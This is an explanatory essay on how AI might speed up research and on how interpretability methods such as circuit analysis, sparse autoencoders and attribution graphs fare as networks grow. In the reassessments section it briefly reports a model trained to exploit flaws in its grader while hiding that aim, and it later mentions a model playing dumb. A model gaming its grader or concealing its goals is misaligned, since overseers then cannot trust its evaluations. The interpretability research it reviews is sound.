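*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, took the finding to mean that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given this a probability below 4%. The group forecast when AI would do research so well that a company would rather rely on it than on the best human researchers. Extending a trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending what staff report about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match one more data point, a 1.2-fold speed-up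 in May, moved the date later. The agreement on 2027 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same assessment.

Progress would keep accelerating only if each gain took less time than the one before. Suppose that better methods double efficiency in eight months, and that the improved AI then achieves each later doubling in 80% of the time the previous one took. The times add up to at most 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40 months, so the formula has efficiency rising without limit within that period. In practice, it would rise only to some physical limit. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, progress slows down even though AI is doing the work.

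Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the case for the step from capability to labour. The step from labour to effort is less certain because experiments need compute. Epoch AI finds that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold, so the number of AI agents doing research could grow faster than the compute available for their experiments. A twofold speed-up without an obvious compute shortage rules out the strongest version of this concern about compute, but Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck later.

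## How methods for reading a network's internals fare as networks grow

Forecasts based on loss or benchmark scores treat a network as a whole, whereas mechanistic interpretability starts from its parts. Larger networks have more parts, so a method that works on a small one may require too many resources or be too inaccurate on a large one.

### Features and circuits

For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The list is often thousands of numbers long. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons process each token's list separately. Interpretability researchers search the activations for features, which are properties of the text that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning Texas. They also look for circuits, which are connected features or components that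 carry out part of a computation.

Neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many features. If a neuron responds to both French text and chemistry, for example, a researcher can't tell which one activated it without examining the other neurons.

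### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Early work on circuits in language models used small networks, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They chose the MMLU exam questions because smaller models could not do them. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, barely better than guessing, when it had to give the letter of the right option, but 32% when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option. It could pick out some of the right answers but couldn't match them to their letters. The group studied only how Chinchilla does this matching, not how it arrives at the answer.

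Their main test was activation patching. They ran the model on one question and saved a component's output. They then ran it on a second question with a different correct letter, replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the model moved towards the first question's answer, the component carried information about that answer.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of neurons. When it answered multiple-choice questions, 32 of the heads and 13 of the blocks, less than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Patching those 45 components at the same time recovered most of the model's accuracy. Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy it. The researchers had no special difficulty finding these components in such a large model.

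Explaining what the heads compute was harder. They seemed to identify options by their position in the list, and Lieberum and colleagues could compress the signals used for this to three dimensions without losing performance. The heads apparently combine a general representation of "nth item in a list" with something specific to the labels A, B, C and D. Changing the punctuation made no difference, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla did badly on those questions anyway. The group wrote the algorithm as a few lines of code, and warned that the names it gave the quantities were only approximately right.

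### Sparse autoencoders and their scaling law

Studying components by hand doesn't reveal which features they use. A sparse autoencoder searches for features automatically. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, training works like this:

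1. Run the language model on ordinary text and record its activations x at one layer, a list of d numbers for each token.
2. Multiply x by a matrix to get a score for each of n possible features, where n is much larger than d.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Each feature has its own direction, which is also a list of d numbers. Multiply the directions of the k remaining features by their scores and add them up, which gives a reconstruction of x.
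5. Adjust the matrix and the directions to make the squared difference between x and the reconstruction smaller, and repeat with more text.

Because only k features can be active at once, the autoencoder does best with directions that are rarely needed but account for much of the input when they are. Researchers then label a feature after reading passages on which it is active.

The group's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Reconstruction error followed a scaling law of the familiar form:

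L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. For GPT-4, the fitted exponent was α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k, with A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k) and a floor of B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k). With 128 active features per token, the law gives:

| Features, n | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
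| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

At 16 million features, the floor makes up about three-quarters of the error. Doubling k, the number of active features, lowers the floor by only about 6%. The law holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. The floor is estimated from a fit, like the floor in a scaling law for loss, and nobody has trained an autoencoder large enough to reach it.

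Gao and colleagues tested how much the error matters by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model as usual. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. With the exponent of 0.15 from the published Chinchilla formula, cutting compute by 90% raises the reducible loss by about 40%. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

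### What the autoencoders miss

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the error was not made up entirely of features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, which a larger one would find. Using open autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, they predicted about half of the error with a linear function of the original activations. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the other half, unlike missing features, stayed roughly constant in size as the autoencoders grew. New autoencoders trained on it alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. This part of the error also raised the language model's loss in proportion to its size.

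One explanation is that some features are curved. Earlier studies found that networks represent some cyclic concepts as circles. An autoencoder adds up a few fixed directions, so around any point it can only produce a flat patch. The more curved the surface, the worse a flat patch fits it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometric Wall* on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature separately. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost without error. On curved surfaces, dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the number of features grew, much as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory of loss, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained in the largest autoencoders.

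The evidence from real networks is less direct. Across 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly extra features reduced the error. But Zaher and colleagues could estimate an error floor at only six layers. The floors were higher where curvature and dimension were higher, which fits the explanation. However, curvature and dimension are correlated in real networks, and six layers are too few to separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would disappear with unlimited features.

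Curved features could also make larger autoencoders less useful. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as dividing a limited number of directions among features. If using more directions on a common curved feature keeps reducing the error, the autoencoder will do that instead of learning rarer features. In a simulation with one such feature, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features. Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes of real features. For artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra directions soon stopped reducing the error.

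The scores of some autoencoders also greatly overstate how much they reconstruct. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which a few extremely large activations dominate the rest. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation. This direction is easy to reconstruct, so an autoencoder can score well overall despite large errors in other directions. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

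The same direction made the results hard to reproduce. For GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important did not reappear when Delisle and Tan trained another autoencoder from a different random start. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely solved this, and 73% to 99.5% of the top features in the affected models then reappeared. But among all features, the share stayed between 44% and 68%. These autoencoders were small and trained only on Wikipedia articles, so larger ones may be more consistent. If they aren't, the features found in a network will depend partly on the autoencoder's random start.

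### Tracing a computation from prompt to answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a method developed at Anthropic for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. They trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, made of features that are rarely active. For a given prompt, they added a correction so that the substitute's output matched the original model's exactly. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weak links to produce an attribution graph. Because the substitute may work differently from the model, they tested each graph by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

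Lindsey's group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated features for saying "Austin", and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the group replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before the second line began. The group found such planning in about half of the poems it examined.

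Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, counting any prompt that taught them something interesting as a success. Even in these cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Several of the failures have known causes. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows that information moved between two tokens but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph omitted how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The heads that Lieberum's group studied in Chinchilla work through where they attend, which these graphs don't explain. The features also miss part of what the neurons do. Without the correction for each prompt, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model matched that model's next token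 on only 50% of test prompts. For a malware request written in scrambled letters, the part of the graph covering the scrambled text was nearly all unexplained error.

Adding features reduces the error but can make the explanation worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Individual features covered narrower situations as the total number of features grew. The graphs are also hard to read. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of links, and tens of thousands often remained after the group removed most of them.

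*ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically groups and labels the features in such graphs. This reduces manual labour and lets researchers study many more prompts, but automatic labels can't supply steps that the graph leaves out. The paper also reports that researchers have found a very similar two-step circuit for state capitals in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reassessments

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma autoencoders, reported that autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe also did better on kinds of request that were not among the examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the team, and his colleagues argued for more pragmatic aims and no longer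 made complete reverse engineering their main goal. They proposed to choose problems where interpretability could soon be useful, measure success on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first.

A probe can only find what someone has labelled, so these results don't rule out autoencoders as a way to discover unexpected features. Lindsey's group studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in its grader while hiding this aim. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject. One of the model's unwanted habits was adding a verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing that feature and related ones cut the probability of this habit from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden aim, so this was an easier test than finding an unknown one.

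In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue for continuing the more ambitious programme with better theory. The number of features in an autoencoder sets how finely it divides concepts. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. The researcher chooses this number, and the resulting features may not match the finest distinctions the network makes. The group wants to adapt renormalisation, the physicists' method of averaging out small details, to find the right level of detail and set an upper limit on how much the discarded details could affect behaviour. Such a limit would be valuable for safety, because a rare failure could come from a detail that an ordinary summary leaves out. So far this is a research plan, and the group doesn't yet know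 which details of a network it can safely ignore. Simon and colleagues are also hopeful, and expect a theory of training and mechanistic interpretability to support each other as physics and biology do.

### Limits of tools, cost and principle

The compute needed to train an autoencoder rises steeply with its number of features, n. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as about n^0.65. Compute per token is roughly proportional to n, so total compute grows as about n^1.65. With 128 active features, halving the reducible error takes about 23 times as many features and therefore about 180 times as much compute.

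Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that, with 8,192 features, 64 of them active, the error was higher for the larger model in six of seven pairs from the same family, though usually only slightly. The error floor is a bigger obstacle than the compute required, because it would remain even with unlimited compute. By Gao's law, going from 16 million features to a billion would reduce the total error only from 23% to 20%.

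The evidence points mainly to limits of present tools. Delisle and Tan made important features far more reproducible by changing how they prepared the activations. Anthropic's method ignores the formation of attention patterns by design, and such design choices can matter a lot. An earlier one, letting each feature contribute directly to all later layers instead of only its own, raised a score for how completely features explain an answer from 0.37 to 0.61 with the same total number of features. The floor may also be a limit of the tool. If it comes from approximating curved features with flat patches, a method that allows for curvature could go below it.

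Methods based only on reconstructing a network's activations have at least one narrow limit in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, these methods can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the two always appear with equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and a single combined feature reconstructs them perfectly. Researchers may be able to separate the two features by finding text in which they occur apart. Reconstruction alone therefore can't give a unique list of features, though it may still be possible to understand the network by other means.

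Any accurate account of a large network may be too long for a person to follow, which would be a more serious limit. The tangled attribution graphs are consistent with this, but they could equally result from features that are too narrow. Nobody has yet established how short an accurate account could be.

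## Whether predictable totals make the internal details unnecessary

If an accurate account of a large network might be too long for anyone to follow, it matters whether anyone needs one. The regularity of loss suggests that they may not. The argument runs like this:

1. Networks that differ inside follow the same aggregate laws.
2. The internal details therefore make no difference to the aggregates.
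3. Anyone who wants to understand networks should therefore study the aggregates and leave the details alone.

Different designs can share almost the same scaling exponent, and retraining a network from different random starting values barely changes its loss. It is reasonable to conclude that some details, such as which neuron does which job, don't affect the loss. But these details may still affect other things, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

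### The case for the large scale

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic defence of studying large systems in their own terms. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that all matter obeys a few basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from them how large collections of particles behave, because new properties appear as a system grows. For example, an ammonia molecule, a pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, obeys the same laws but never turns inside out, so it stays left-handed or right-handed.

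Scientists can also know the laws that govern a system's parts for a long time before they can explain its large-scale behaviour. Superconductivity is the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone managed to. Similarly, researchers can't tell which abilities a larger neural network will have just by reading every parameter of a smaller one.

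Anderson's essay doesn't support ignoring the parts, though. He thought explaining a whole system by building up from its parts was nearly impossible, but breaking a system down into its parts could be very fruitful. One of his examples was genetics, which biochemistry had transformed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest essay for AI Frontiers. They describe networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own decisions. Many drivers couldn't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

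They also argue that any short explanation of a leading model must leave things out. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a kilobyte were enough to describe how the model behaves, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

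The essay also lists methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a network's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set different layers of the network to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack.

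The length argument works against a complete account of a network, but a single behaviour may still have a short explanation, just as one sentence can explain how to look up any of the millions of numbers in a telephone directory. Length is a more serious problem for showing that a network contains nothing dangerous, because that requires checking everything. But an average leaves out even more of the unusual cases than a short explanation does. Representation engineering also works on a network's internal activity, so the essay supports studying the inside at a coarser level but gives no reason to rely on loss or benchmark scores alone.

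### What an average leaves open

A rare fault can go unnoticed in the average loss, just as a new skill at arithmetic can. Suppose that a model goes wrong in one context per million, and that its loss there is 10 nats higher than it should be. This means that it gives the right token about 22,000 times too little probability. The average loss rises by

10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001

which is a two-thousandth of the 0.02 or so by which random starting values can change the loss. A widely used model would still show the fault often:

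| How often the fault occurs | Rise in average loss | Occurrences in a billion contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

A low average loss puts some limit on bad mistakes. Loss is never negative, so if a share q of tokens have a loss of 10 or more, they add at least 10q to the average, and q can be at most a tenth of that average. A model with an average loss of 0.76 could therefore have a loss of 10 or more on up to 7.6% of tokens. Guaranteeing a share below one in a million would require an average below 0.00001, which is impossible for text with any real uncertainty in it. Measuring the average more precisely wouldn't help, because many different patterns of mistakes give the same average.

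An experiment with real models shows how much a total can hide. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it, or did neither. The copies differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93% of the answers on average.

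The group then tried sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. In these pairs the first sentence never implies the second, and guessing would score 50%:

| Type of pair | Example | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The nurse thanked the pilot" / "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
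| Two people joined by "and" | "The nurse saw the pilot and the guest" / "The pilot saw the guest" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Phrase with a preposition | "The nurse near the pilot saw the guests" / "The guests saw the pilot" | 4% | 41% | 76% |

Copies of the model that scored almost the same on the ordinary test had learned quite different rules. The copies all started from the same pretrained parameters, and McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation. On most other kinds of test sentence, however, the copies succeeded or failed together.

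This experiment is stronger evidence against relying on one total than for examining a model's internals, because a second set of test scores revealed the difference. But someone first had to suspect the shortcut and write sentences that would expose it. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut have parameters in separate basins of the loss surface. In principle, researchers could therefore have sorted the copies into two groups before anyone thought of the test.

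Theories of typical networks have a related limit. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* describes a theory that treats a network as one member of a large population with random starting values. Theorists can use it to calculate, for example, how the learning rate should differ between layers. One commenter imagined GPT-3 stating that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, and asked whether the theory could help anyone tell a genuine mistake from playing dumb. The reply was that researchers first need a theory to have the right concepts for detecting lies. That may be true, but a theory of the population would be only a start, because even with a perfect one, a developer could predict the 19% average for swapped sentences and still not know whether their own copy scores 0% or 66%.

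### When the parts explain the total

Gases are the usual example of a total that doesn't depend on the details, but physicists can derive the gas law from molecules. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces at speed v between two walls a distance s apart. It hits a given wall once every 2s/v seconds, and each hit reverses its direction, which transfers momentum of 2mv to the wall. The average force is the momentum divided by the time, or mv²/s. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure P:

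PV = N·m·⟨v²⟩

where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed towards or away from the wall. In a gas at temperature T, m⟨v²⟩ equals kT, where k is a constant, so PV = NkT. This is the ideal gas law, with the gas measured in molecules.

Deriving the ideal gas law from the motion of molecules explains why their individual paths don't matter. The derivation also shows where the law will fail, because it assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. Neither assumption holds for a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at room temperature, and the law overstates its pressure by more than a tenth. Without such a derivation for neural scaling laws, forecasters can't tell where those laws will stop holding.

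Networks, unlike gases, can also depend heavily on a few parts. When a total combines n independent contributions of similar size, its random variation is roughly 1/√n of the total. For the 10²² molecules in a litre of air, that is about one part in 10¹¹, and removing any one molecule makes no noticeable difference. A network's parameters are neither independent nor equally important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few individual parameters are critical to two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Setting the largest parameters to zero in a Qwen and a Gemma model did no harm, so size alone doesn't show whether a parameter matters.

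Induction heads are the best-known case in which parts of a language model explain a change in its total loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe them as half of a two-step circuit that continues repeated patterns. Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, and the model has just reached "Mrs" again:

1. An attention head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the token after it, so "Dursley" carries a record that it followed "Mrs".
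2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for tokens that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and makes it more likely to come next.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. The final difference was about the same at every model size. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, producing a visible bump in the loss curve. Changes on individual tokens were also consistent with the formation of induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they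 now expected "Mrs Dursley".

Timing alone might reflect a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the networks. One-layer models can't combine heads from two layers, and they formed no induction heads and benefited little from earlier text. When the researchers altered the design so that one head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models gained the benefit too, and larger models gained it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit. The researchers didn't remove heads from their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training, so the evidence for those models is correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that induction circuits formed as loss suddenly fell in a small, controlled model.

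Induction heads may not account for most of what models learn from their context, although the group hypothesised that they do. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note a rival finding that different heads, called function vector heads, are responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples.

Aoyama and colleagues also found a simple formula for when induction heads form:

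tokens of training ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each batch and C is their length in tokens. The formula leaves out model size because it made no significant difference. It predicts that the heads will form after about 46 million tokens with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and after about 410 million with 512 such passages. For models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the observed values at r = 0.986. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed. So the appearance of a particular mechanism can follow a regular law, as totals do.

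Another result partly supports those who distrust lists of components. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time (one has 7 billion in total) through ten points in training. Of the heads that counted as induction heads either soon after the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third did so both times. Some of those that dropped out still contributed to the task in a different role. The copying method remained even after many of the heads that first carried it out had stopped doing so. Individual heads were therefore too fine a level of detail for describing what the network had learned, but the method is still an internal fact that the loss doesn't reveal.

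### Positions in between

Simon and colleagues expect that deep learning will need to be studied at three levels, analogous to physics, biology and psychology. The physics would be what they call learning mechanics, which would derive laws for quantities such as loss from the basic facts of training. The biology would be mechanistic interpretability, and the psychology would be the study of models' abilities, personality and goals.

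Some researchers place learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training, furthest from psychology, with interpretability in between, even though learning mechanics deals mainly with aggregates. They explain that the theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. A large-scale description of a network is therefore not automatically closer to the behaviour that people care about. For example, average loss covers the whole network, but it is less useful than a well-chosen feature would be for determining whether a model is lying.

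Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that a circuit occupies a limited set of components, and that only a small fraction of features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when and why these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability research gives theorists specific things to explain, and several groups have already built mathematical models of how induction heads form. The formula that Aoyama's group found also connects the two fields, although it is a fit to measurements and nobody has derived its exponents.

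Greenspan and colleagues propose scale-aware interpretability, a plan for limiting the effects of discarded details. It relies on the distinction in renormalisation between relevant and irrelevant details. In a simple case, each round of averaging multiplies a detail's influence by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the influence to about a thousandth, and physicists call the detail irrelevant. If the factor is 1.5, ten rounds make it about 58 times larger, and they call the detail relevant.

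Which details of a network matter depends on what the coarse description has to preserve. A fault that occurs once in a million contexts can be left out if the description only has to preserve the average loss, but not if it has to preserve the worst thing the model might do.

Such a method needs a natural way to order details from coarse to fine. Some image generators start with noise and remove it in stages, settling the broad layout before the textures, so the amount of noise provides an order. Language models have several possible orderings, including one by the length of text over which a pattern extends, and nobody knows which to use or how to combine them. The group doesn't claim that networks meet the strict conditions for renormalisation in physics. Small details may also regularly affect large-scale behaviour in networks, in which case no coarse description would be reliable.

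### What could change each side's mind

People who favour large-scale measurements could test whether totals alone predict important behaviour. For example, they could train a hundred copies of a model, as McCoy's group did, and use a few totals to predict which copies rely on a shortcut. One total was clearly not enough in 2019, but a larger and better-chosen set might be. If internal measurements never improved such predictions, even for rare behaviour, there would be little practical reason to make them.

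Interpretability researchers could attempt the same task from the other direction, using only the copies' internals and ordinary data to predict which copies will fail a test that another group has kept secret. The discovery of the separate basins comes close to this, but the copies' scores were already public. Researchers could also use the parts of small networks to predict a change in a larger network's total, such as a bend in its scaling law. So far, they have explained such changes afterwards. Olsson's group explained a bump that was already visible in the loss curve, and the formula for its timing uses batch size and passage length but no information from inside the network.

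To persuade Hendrycks and Hiscott, an interpretability method would also have to outperform simpler ones on problems its developers didn't choose. Scale-aware interpretability researchers would have to state a limit on what the discarded details can do in a real language model, then let other people search for an input that violates that limit.
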